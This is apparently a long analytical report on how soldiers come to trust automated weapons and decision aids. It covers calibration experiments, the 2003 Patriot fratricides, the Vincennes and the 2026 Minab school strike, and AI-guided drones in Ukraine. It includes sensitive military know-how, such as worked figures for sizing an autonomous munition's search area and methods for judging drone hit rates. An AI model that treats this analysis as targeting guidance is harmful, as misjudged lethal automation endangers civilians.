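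How people learn about a machine's reliability may matter most. Many of the Cameron students distrusted their aid after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was good. People in the aircraft task saw no running score for the adviser and read only that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The cadets changed their answers after 8.5% of the recommendations when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and after 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The description made little difference to the public (11.7% and 11.4%).

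Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets were well calibrated. It was sensible of the cadets to pay attention to testing, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right. Officers who trust test reports will be well calibrated only if the reports are good, and they may be easier to mislead than people who ignore such reports.

Some people may also not consider a machine's advice at all. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments in which people made decisions about lethal force in realistic simulations while researchers recorded their behaviour. The results suggested that people who see an AI's data sometimes give it no weight, contrary to what most researchers assume. A simple count of changed answers can't distinguish these people from those who considered the advice and disagreed.

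### From advice to release

Researchers have concentrated on systems that give advice partly because militaries already use them on a large scale. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) refers to reports that decision-support systems were central to US and Israeli operations against Iran. The crew of an autonomous munition has no recommendation to check, so figures such as the cadets' 3.9% are no guide to how often a crew would release a weapon it should hold back.

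Findings about how people form expectations are more likely to apply to weapon crews. Like the people in these experiments, a crew has to turn a reported accuracy or a few remembered results into a belief about the next use. There is no obvious reason soldiers would update their beliefs at the correct rate just because the machine is a weapon. They may do worse, since they see fewer results and often can't tell whether a distant fire is the right vehicle burning.

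Someone who rejects an AI's identification of an aircraft can still use their own, but a crew that refuses to release a munition may have no other way to reach the target. Experiments on advice therefore probably understate the pressure to use a weapon that people distrust.

Organisations can also produce overreliance that tests of individual operators would not detect. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, senior commanders are at fault. Israel's Lavender system, which recommended people as targets in Gaza, may be an example. According to early reports, operators had only seconds to approve each strike. In a separate note, Kahn and colleagues write that these reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, an individual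 operator's trust in Lavender had little influence on how many of its errors led to strikes.

Mezzacappa and colleagues observed Army events that came closer to the use of a weapon than most of this research. In one, 18 soldiers in three groups used an armed drone, with a different level of success in each group. They answered questions about trust before training, after training and after using the drone. This is close to the right design, but the soldiers dropped training rounds on fixed targets they already knew about. The exercise ended when all three drones broke. The researchers were still analysing their data when they published, and hadn't reported whether trust followed performance.

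Researchers could test trust in a released weapon in a simulator. They could give crews a munition, tell them its false-alarm rate, and have them draw its search area, with no way to intervene afterwards. Suppose the crews must keep the chance of attacking any harmless vehicle below 10%. If the weapon mistakes 5% of harmless vehicles for targets, and its errors are independent, the area should contain no more than two harmless vehicles. If the rate is 1%, the area can contain up to ten. If traffic is evenly spread, a well-calibrated crew would therefore draw an area about five times as large for the better weapon. The researchers could then withhold the false-alarm rate and show the crews only the explosions, to see whether the areas they draw still depend on which weapon they have.

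## What have wrong engagements shown about trust?

Wrong engagements in war can show how crews act when they believe a missile is about to kill them, a belief no simulator can create. Investigators can sometimes compare the weapon's recorded data with what its users remember, and ask whether the sensor misread the scene, the software applied a bad rule, people supplied wrong data, or somebody trusted a result they should have doubted. Because nobody investigates crews that trusted their weapon just as much and were lucky, these cases can show how misplaced trust leads to a wrong attack, but not how often it does.

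| Date | Intended target | What the weapon hit | Who or what chose it | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 May 1982 | A group of British warships | The merchant ship *Atlantic Conveyor* | The missiles' seekers | 12 |
| 3 July 1988 | An Iranian fighter | An Iran Air airliner | The crew of USS *Vincennes* | 290 |
| 11 December 1988 | A practice target | The merchant ship *Jagvivek* | The missile's seeker | 1 |
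| 23 March 2003 | An anti-radar missile | A British Tornado jet | Patriot's software, and a crew that accepted its answer | 2 |
| 2 April 2003 | A ballistic missile | A US Navy F/A-18 jet | Patriot's software, then the missile's seeker | 1 |
| 28 February 2026 | An Iranian military compound | A school in Minab | Planners with outdated data | More than 150 |

### Two Patriot shootdowns in Iraq

Patriot is an American air-defence system in which a radar tracks objects, a computer classifies them and a small crew in a van supervises the launchers. MIT Technology Review says the computer's conclusions appear as icons on the crew's screen, and the system exchanges coded signals with friendly aircraft, a method known as identification friend or foe (IFF). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During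 the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that the crew had less than 10 seconds to decide what to do. The battery fired, killing both men in the Tornado. A British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, that the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had probably failed, and that the battery lacked full communications with other units.

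The radar had detected a real object, but the rule misclassified it. A friendly IFF reply or a call to another unit might have corrected the mistake. Without either, the crew had to judge for itself whether the computer was wrong, with only a few seconds to decide and little training in questioning it.

Commanders then wanted each target checked again before firing, but they also wanted to keep automatic mode. Hawley (2017) reports in *Patriot Wars* that they had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so the computer could still track and classify objects but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This precaution led to the second shootdown, on 2 April.

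1. Patriot's software reported an incoming ballistic missile. There was no missile, and investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare to fire.
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either didn't know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.
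4. The interceptor flew towards the reported missile and switched on its own seeker. The seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, and Hawley's earlier report both treat the Tornado and the F/A-18 as misclassified. In Hawley's 2017 account, however, the software had classified interference as a missile, and the F/A-18 happened to be nearby. Better criteria for telling aircraft from missiles might therefore have saved the Tornado but probably not the F/A-18.

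In its last seconds, the interceptor behaved much like a loitering munition. People had sent it to where they expected one particular object, and it attacked another that its seeker accepted. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had fired on an aircraft.

An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because, in its view, he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. The director could have aborted, but he thought a ballistic missile was seconds away, and aborting could have let a real one kill the people he was protecting.

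### Why the crews believed the screen

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that operated briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard's designers expected it to fight at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when the risk of a mistaken shot would hardly have mattered. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. When it entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode, partly because early studies had found the mode's rules too brittle for ambiguous situations.

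In the Gulf War of 1991, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because they could not work through each interception by hand in time. Scientists later disputed how many Scuds the crews had destroyed, and there were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft. But the Army was proud of the result, and in Hawley's account its pride turned into unwarranted trust. Success against Scuds had raised confidence in the weapon's ability to recognise other kinds of target.

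The Army also had evidence that this trust was too high. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but Hawley found that developers didn't fully correct the problem and that the warnings didn't reach the training courses. Many users still believed the system couldn't confuse an aircraft with a missile. He describes a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

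Training reinforced this belief. Crews practised fixed drills, and units judged them by how well they performed those drills. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot's control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had "atrophied." The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its board of inquiry called Patriot too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard."

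Hawley is an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In an unpublished 1992 paper, he had warned against relying on automatic mode, so he had some stake in showing that the shootdowns confirmed his warning. But the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about operator control, and the Army's own board criticised the training.

The failure of trust in a sense began years before anyone in the van saw the Tornado's icon. The crews had apparently believed what their instructors told them, but nobody had effectively passed on the bad test results.

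The number of friendly aircraft made the misclassification problem much worse. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two wrong engagements made up 18% of the 11 engagements by American units, even though they amounted to only about one for every 20,500 flights. With the same number of missiles and flights, 95% of engagements would have been correct only if the rate had been about one wrong engagement per 86,000 flights.

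The comparison is rough, because interference led to the second shootdown, not a misread aircraft. Eleven engagements are also too few to establish a long-run error rate, and the result is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%. Still, an instructor could truthfully have told crews that Patriot hardly ever fired at a friendly aircraft, and the crews could have wrongly concluded that an alert was almost certainly correct.

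The board also found that the IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. People without Patriot's computer also made mistakes. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, though nobody was hurt.

### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, fifteen years before the Patriot shootdowns, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner that the ship's Aegis air-defence system had tracked correctly. The ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, after radio warnings had gone unanswered, the captain ordered the crew to fire two missiles. All 290 people on board died.

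Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, compared the crew's reports with the data Aegis had recorded. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the recording showed that it climbed steadily until the missiles hit it. They had also reported a military IFF code that they associated with Iran's F-14 fighters, but the recording showed only a civilian-type code.

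Investigators thought the military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. An operator had apparently left his equipment set to read signals from the airfield instead of adjusting it to follow the airliner. Fogarty attributed the other mistaken reports largely to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack, which led them to fit new information to a threat they already believed in. The captain of USS *Sides*, a nearby frigate that was also tracking the airliner, had judged that it was no threat.

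The sensors were therefore largely right, but the crew gave the captain wrong reports. He trusted what they told him, and nobody checked the reports well enough against the readings. Wrong engagements can result from misplaced trust in colleagues under pressure as well as from automation.

The equipment was partly to blame, however. The large screens that the commanders watched didn't show altitude. An operator had to read it from a smaller display and compare successive numbers to work out whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A simple arrow showing this might have exposed the mistake.

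It's hard to say whether automatic fire would have spared the airliner, because that depends on the firing rule. The recorded data showed the airliner climbing, so a rule that required a fast descent towards the ship would have rejected it as a target. But if the rule allowed fire at any unidentified aircraft within a certain distance, the airliner could still have been shot down without anyone misreading the data.

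The *Vincennes* became a standard case in research on how people use machines, but Hawley found no mention of it when he reviewed two decades of Patriot's human-factors assessments.

### How the Navy and the Army used automatic modes

Aegis crews can divide control between people and software more finely than Patriot crews could in 2003. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre describes how they write rules, called doctrine statements, for tracks based on features such as speed, height and direction. A crew can require a person to approve every shot under one rule and allow automatic fire under another, for example only against fast missiles that come in low over the water. A separate key-operated switch can prevent the weapons from firing at all.

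Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing. Hawley writes that once a crew had switched it on, they had few chances to influence how the computer chose its engagements. Putting the launchers on standby was an attempt to create such a chance, but it failed because the director was thinking of only one of the two effects of returning a launcher to ready.

The two services also organised their crews differently. On an Aegis cruiser, a room full of specialists works under a captain who is responsible for the ship and knows the rules in use. Scharre reports that Aegis crews test their doctrine statements before relying on them. In a Patriot battery, two people in a van ran the engagement, sometimes with a poor communications link even to their own battalion. Hawley doesn't regard Patriot units as high-reliability organisations, a term for groups, such as submarine crews, that stay wary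 even when nothing has gone wrong for a long time.

This comparison favours the Navy, but nobody has published how many mistaken tracks each service's crews faced and stopped. The *Vincennes* had Aegis and a roomful of specialists when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. Finer control over the software gives a crew more chances to prevent software errors, but it doesn't ensure that the crew will read the screens correctly.

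The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, first responded to the 2003 shootdowns by going to the opposite extreme and withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The batteries then needed specific permission for every shot, which often takes longer to get than a ballistic missile's flight allows. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war. It did no harm only because Iraq had no more missiles to fire.

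The Army later made more measured changes. It revised the software and tried out a coordination centre, similar in concept to the room on an Aegis cruiser, to take over firing decisions from the crew in the van. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught operators how to check the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong.

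The Army tested the new software and the coordination centre in an exercise after training that lasted until the summer of 2006. Crews attended the planned sessions but didn't reach the required standard. Hawley, whose team observed the test, found that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft were still far too frequent. In 2017 he wrote that courses were still not substantially longer and that the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

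### How much protection does a supervisor give?

Hawley concludes from this record that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system." Taken literally, this means such a crew stops almost none of the computer's errors.

Suppose Patriot's software labels 100 tracks as missiles and is wrong about 10 of them. A crew that approves every attack makes 10 wrong attacks. A crew that catches eight of the mistakes, but also rejects one real missile in 20, makes two wrong attacks and lets four or five missiles through. Hawley in effect claims that poorly trained crews perform much like the first crew. To test this properly, researchers would have to give crews with different amounts of training the same mixture of real and false tracks and count how many of each they reject.

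The available evidence, including laboratory findings on automation bias, mostly supports him. Neither crew in 2003 prevented a wrong attack, and crews in the later test made similar mistakes even with better software. But the crews of 2003 had also learned to trust the computer without question, so it is unclear from their cases whether they needed more training or different training. More hours of the same drills might have made them quicker to approve a false track.

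Hawley himself has doubts about training as a remedy. He no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for someone who watches a nearly autonomous system, because people find it hard to stay alert for hours and then understand a crisis within seconds. General Michael Vane, who asked for the study of the shootdowns, described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. If even good crews can't do that job reliably, a rule that requires a human supervisor gives less protection than it appears to.

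Training is still worthwhile, particularly if instructors show crews false tracks and make them explain why they believe or reject each one. But the Defense Science Board also recommended measures that depend less on the crew's alertness. Working identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment would rule out many friendly aircraft as targets before an operator had to judge them. Safe corridors for returning aircraft would keep them away from places where a battery might mistake them for missiles.

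The main argument for keeping automatic modes despite wrong engagements is that an attack can come too fast for a crew to approve every shot. If 20 ballistic missiles arrive within a minute and a crew needs 10 seconds to approve each shot, it can approve only six. Hawley accepts this argument and says he doesn't oppose highly automated air defences. He warns that operators who intervene too much in a heavy attack can also cause a disaster.

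The mix of objects in the sky is also different in a heavy attack. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, while the coalition flew the same number of sorties and Patriot made the same two errors, those errors would have been 0.2% of engagements instead of 18%. The Defense Science Board similarly wrote that Patriot's largely automatic procedure would suit heavy missile attacks but had been a poor match for Iraq. A crew should therefore be able to change modes as the threat changes, and everyone who gives orders has to know which mode is on. The tactical director's mistake in April 2003 shows how easily someone giving orders can be wrong about the mode.

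Kuwait experienced both kinds of error within days during the 2026 war with Iran. On 2 March, during an Iranian attack, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E jets, whose six crew members all survived. US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the jets. That account points to a pilot rather than to automation in Kuwait's Patriot batteries, which had been an obvious possible cause. The newspaper's sources said that Kuwaiti forces were on high alert and had declared the jets hostile when they appeared on radar, according to Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026).

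Reuters couldn't confirm the story, according to Newsbomb's *WSJ*, a Greek account of it. In September, a Congressional Research Service tally listed the three jets as lost to friendly fire (Valduga, 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*). If the preliminary account is right, a pilot made the final decision to attack, and keeping a person in control didn't protect the F-15Es.

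The opposite error occurred early in the war, when an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command centre in Kuwait. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that an Army investigation has determined that the drone evaded the defences, according to *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded U.S. defenses* (2026), a story carried by MPR News. The two incidents may have had different causes, but a commander who responded to the lost jets by making every shot harder to approve would have increased the risk of letting another drone through.

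### Ships that nobody meant to hit

A Patriot crew can try to stop an engagement, but the people who fired the missiles in the next two cases had to trust before launch that the seeker would find the right ship.

In December 1988 a US Navy F/A-18 fired a Harpoon with a dummy warhead at a practice target off Hawaii. The *Jagvivek*, an Indian merchant ship, had sailed before receiving a warning about the exercise and had strayed into the range. The missile's radar locked on to the ship instead of the target, and the impact killed a crew member.

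The seeker found a ship and steered towards it, roughly as its designers intended. Neither its radar nor its targeting rule could show that this ship had no part in the exercise. The failure was in the information about the range, which the pilot and the people running the exercise wrongly believed was clear.

The Exocets that hit the *Atlantic Conveyor* in May 1982 followed a similar rule, but British warships had also fired chaff to deceive the missiles' radar. The *Atlantic Conveyor*, a converted container ship, had no chaff of her own. The strike killed 12 people and started a fire that burned most of the helicopters on board, which British troops needed ashore.

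The Americans could have searched the range again and delayed the shot, because nobody was attacking them. The Argentine pilots could hardly have waited for a clearer view without flying further into the British defences, and they regarded every ship in the group as an enemy. They may have expected the seeker to make mistakes and still thought the attack worthwhile, so their reliance on it doesn't show that they overtrusted it.

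### The school at Minab

The 2026 strike on a school in southern Iran differs from all of these cases because people chose the exact location and the missiles hit it. On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawks hit an elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation that relies on unnamed officials.

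The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated it from the compound and it had its own entrances, and that by 2018 it had a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility.

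In February 2026 planners put this entry and other possible targets into Maven, the military software described earlier. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, though the officials couldn't explain why. Palantir, which makes the software, says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

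The error began in the data, and misplaced trust then made it less likely that anyone would catch it. In Lee and See's terms, the staff seem to have been wrong about what the software was for. It could have combined the information in its database perfectly and still recommended the school. Palantir has since added a function that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the matter. Staff who wrongly assumed that Maven already did this may now have a better reason to rely on it, provided someone measures how many errors the new function misses.

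Time pressure and staff cuts also removed chances to notice the mistake. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, leaving one of ten team members at Central Command, and none of their members reviewed the school. Officials don't know whether a review would have caught the error, though someone with a recent satellite image would have had a fair chance.

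A more accurate missile would not have saved the children. Test results for the Tomahawk could justify confidence that it would hit the chosen building, but not that the building was still military. Commanders using a weapon that selects its own targets would still depend on information about whether sites are still military when they chose its search area and permitted targets.

The Pentagon has not published its findings. In early March investigators thought American forces were probably responsible, Stewart and Ali reported for Reuters in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Hegseth soon announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for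 months. The details about old data and reliance on Maven come from those officials, and the published report could differ.

In the latest official findings, released in September, the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence." The report isn't binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes.

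In mid-October a Pentagon official said the American investigation was still under way. Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until at least after the November elections, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. By early December there was no sign that the Pentagon had released it. Both the House and Senate versions of the delayed defence bill include provisions meant to make the department hand it over.

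## How is reliability judged once a weapon is in use?

The planners who listed the school at Minab as a military site used outdated information. A weapon's test results can also go out of date. A drone that passed its trials in May may carry new software by July, and by November the enemy may have changed its camouflage and the trees will have lost their leaves. Crews then judge the drone largely by how it has performed in combat. Combat is more realistic than any trial, but its results are much harder to interpret.

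### When old test results stop applying

A test measures one version of the software on one set of objects in one set of surroundings, and the enemy can change the objects quickly. Ukrainian investigators recovered Russian drones with unencrypted software and could read which kinds of object the Russians had trained it to attack. In the city of Zaporizhzhia, defenders now prop plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse such software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Any success rate the Russians had measured for propane tanks probably no longer holds for tanks behind the sheeting.

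Changing the drone can also affect reliability. CSIS's early 2025 study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes ZIR, a Ukrainian module containing a camera and recogniser. It fits almost any strike drone, but each new type needs manual adjustments that can take from several weeks to a month. The recogniser may also do better or worse on the new drone because a fixed-wing aircraft, for example, approaches faster and at a different angle than a quadcopter.

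The table lists changes that should prompt a new test, with a quick check for each.

| Change | Why old results may not hold | A quick check |
|---|---|---|
| New software version | Retraining can alter the answer for any object | Rerun the full set of recorded cases |
| New camera or airframe | The recogniser sees targets from another height, angle or speed | Fly it over known vehicles without a warhead |
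| New camouflage or decoys | The weapon misses more targets or accepts more false ones | Add footage of them to the recorded cases |
| New season or region | Backgrounds and civilian vehicles differ | Fly over the area and count what the weapon would have attacked |
| The enemy captures a working weapon | Its engineers can search for disguises that work | Try likely disguises on an identical weapon |
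| A run of unexplained misses | Any of the above, or bad luck | Compare results with other units |

Under the American directive, software changes require new tests, and the services must monitor whether changes in a weapon's surroundings call for further testing. It's unclear how often this happens. A War on the Rocks article calls the Pentagon's traditional approach "test now, deploy forever", and reports that the operational test office has dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list since losing half its staff. The article is about generative AI, which it contrasts with narrower military systems that do one task and stay fixed. The target-recognition software in Ukrainian drones does only one task, but its makers keep retraining it, so old test results can be misleading there too.

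Ukraine has no official policy or framework for AI-driven autonomous weapons, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. Decisions about retesting therefore probably rest with makers and units. New enemy equipment is one reason they act. When a new type of drone appears, the team behind Zvook, a network of microphones that identifies aircraft by sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings to retrain its software. It then updates every sensor remotely.

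Frequent software updates limit how much evidence a unit can gather about each version. Suppose a developer changes a drone's software every month, and a unit gets ten checked results in that time. Even if all ten are correct, they rule out only error rates above about 26%, and the unit has to start again with the next version. Thirty such units could pool 300 results, which would rule out error rates above 1% if all were correct and independent.

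### What a combat record leaves out

A drone crew often knows that it hit something but not what it hit. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, a summary of a Reuters report from November 2025, describes a pilot's hit on "what appeared to be a Russian tank" about 20 kilometres away. The pilot said he could never have reached it without AI guidance. He may well be right about that, but a hit on a dummy or an abandoned tank could have looked much the same.

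VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes a Ukrainian team sending a Bumblebee, a small attack quadcopter, against a warehouse where they thought a Russian drone crew was sheltering. Another drone filmed it exploding against the outer wall, and the pilot expected that the Russians would have to move. The strike would count as a success if measured by hits or abandoned positions, but it couldn't be measured by casualties because it's unclear whether the explosion injured anyone.

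Misses are more easily left out of records than hits. A drone that goes silent before impact may have hit its target, missed it or crashed in a field, and a unit may omit such flights because it doesn't know how to classify them. Strikes on the wrong target are probably under-reported too, though there seems to be no public estimate of how often. A crew that reports a burned tractor can expect awkward questions, which it could avoid by reporting a burned vehicle. The incident collection in the US Senate's draft defence bill would help only if crews knew about their mistakes and were willing to report them.

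Operators also release weapons where they expect them to work. Suppose crews using a type of drone that searches for armoured vehicles have 200 opportunities to attack, half in open fields and half in woodland. The drone would hit a correct target 80% of the time in fields and 30% in woodland. The crews suspect this, so they release it on 90 of the opportunities in fields and 10 of those in woodland. On average, 75 of these 100 attacks hit a correct target (72 in fields and three in woodland). Suppose that in 10 of the 25 failures the drone hits something else but the video looks like a success, in another 10 it disappears without a trace, and in five it visibly misses.

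| What someone counts | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 opportunities, if the crews had always released | 110 of 200 | 55% |
| The 100 actual releases, judged correctly | 75 of 100 | 75% |
| The same releases, with wrong hits counted as successes | 85 of 100 | 85% |
| The same, without the drones that disappeared | 85 of 90 | 94% |

A commander who relies on the 94% figure and orders the drone into woodland will get 30%. The crews were right to prefer fields, and their caution is a sign of well-calibrated trust. But their record is weak evidence of how the drone would perform in places they avoided. It also hides that 10 of the 85 recorded hits were on the wrong thing.

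The choice of attacks can also make a weapon look worse than it is. The Bumblebee crew attacked the warehouse only after two other pilots had failed with ordinary drones because of jamming. If units save their best drones for the hardest tasks, comparing hit rates will understate how much better those drones are. To correct for both effects, a unit would have to record the attacks it considered and declined as well as those it made, include lost drones in the total, and have someone outside the crew check a random sample of the hits.

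### Why drones in Ukraine finish their own attacks

With *target lock*, a pilot can mark a target on the video and let the drone's software follow it if the radio link fails. Many Ukrainian drones have this function because the link tends to fail just before impact, when the drone is low, far from its pilot and close to enemy jammers.

A drone's own manoeuvres are another reason for this, besides jamming. The Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses at medium range, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in Ukraine's 413th drone regiment, says that a steep dive or sharp manoeuvre can point the drone's antenna away from the satellite, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which summarises a Business Insider report. Long-range drones also have to cope without satellite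 navigation. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), the Ukrainian defence ministry describes drones that compare roads and rivers below them with stored satellite pictures, then switch to autonomous control for the final approach.

Ukraine adopted such guidance quickly. In 2024 its forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million that the country built that year. The military had announced no target for 2025, but Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that it wanted to raise the share to at least half that year (Breaking Defense, 2025). According to the newsletter Trench Art, AI guidance spread widely among short-range drones in 2025 and medium-range ones in 2026. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that most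 of those strikes, made over three months, used AI guidance, but who gave no hit rate.

CSIS says that autonomous navigation in the last stretch of flight raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so units need one or two drones for each target instead of eight or nine. These figures are roughly consistent, since a unit would need about eight drones on average at a 12% success rate and 1.3 at 75%. CSIS also says that strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed, but that is true only if the starting rate was near 20%. From 10%, they would become seven to eight times more likely to succeed.

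CSIS based its study on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, many of whom have reasons to be optimistic. CSIS notes that users expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point, so "success" is a fairly loose standard.

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) offers a partial check on the lower figure. It describes six months that Jajcay, a volunteer with no commercial stake, spent on a Ukrainian attack-drone team in 2024 and 2025. He estimated that 20–30% of the team's missions succeeded overall, according to Jalopnik's *Why Cheap FPV Drones Aren't The Future Of Airpower*. That is slightly higher than CSIS's estimate for piloted drones. A success rate of 70–80% would be roughly three times his figure, but no comparable independent figure for AI-guided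 drones seems to be public.

The size of the claimed improvement is still plausible, because so many attacks fail when the link is lost. Suppose a pilot keeps the link until impact on three flights in ten, hits the target on six in ten of those, and misses whenever the link fails. The overall success rate is 18%. If target lock gets nine drones in ten through the final stretch and eight in ten of those hit, the rate rises to 72%. The pilot chose the target in both cases, so the drone hasn't become any better at telling a tank from a tractor. A high success rate for target lock is therefore good evidence that the drone will reach what its pilot marked, but a crew can learn almost nothing from it about what the drone would choose alone.

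### What is known about recognition

The evidence on recognition is weaker and shows worse performance. As noted earlier, Ihor Matviyuk estimated that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets. Air Force Times reports that his company, Aero Center, and every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times leave the final decision to a person because of the risk to civilians. These companies know their own software well, and their caution suggests that they don't yet trust it to choose among people and vehicles.

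CSIS is more positive in places. It reports that the distance at which Ukrainian drones recognise targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions. It also says that AI software can detect decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. But the same study says that precision drops in the complex conditions of a real war, and it lists decoys and camouflage among the main problems for target recognition. Both claims about decoys could be true, if they refer to different kinds. A heat camera would probably expose a cold inflatable tank as a decoy, but might not expose one with a heater inside.

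A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, which tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with moving targets such as a vehicle on rough ground. CSIS, however, reports that one such system, ZIR, can engage vehicles moving at up to 64 kilometres an hour. The accounts may differ because the pilot tested a different or older product, or because the ZIR figure was measured on a smooth road.

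The highest reported success rate is for interceptor drones, which attack other drones in the air. UNITED24 Media puts it "as high as 95%" with AI assistance. That is the top of a range, not an average. Selecting the right target is also much easier for an interceptor than for a drone over a village, because the sky contains fewer civilian objects to confuse with a target.

### Reports of drones that chose for themselves

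The best-known Ukrainian case is a 2024 test near Bakhmut, which Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the founder of Aero Center, described to *New Scientist* in 2026. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards Russian positions in about ten minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator" mode, searching a set area and attacking whatever their software recognised. Operators had no video and couldn't intervene, according to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. Piloted drones sent afterwards found a couple of dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

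According to UNITED24 Media, Kokhanovskyy said of the drones, "Everything it sees will be killed." The results don't support that much confidence. If one drone accounted for each body and one for the truck, about seven of the ten drones are unaccounted for. On a busy part of the front, artillery or another unit's drones might also have killed the soldiers. Watson's *Ukraine* points out that Kokhanovskyy wasn't present and that nobody can check his account independently. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* notes that it's also unclear how well the drones chose targets compared with human pilots.

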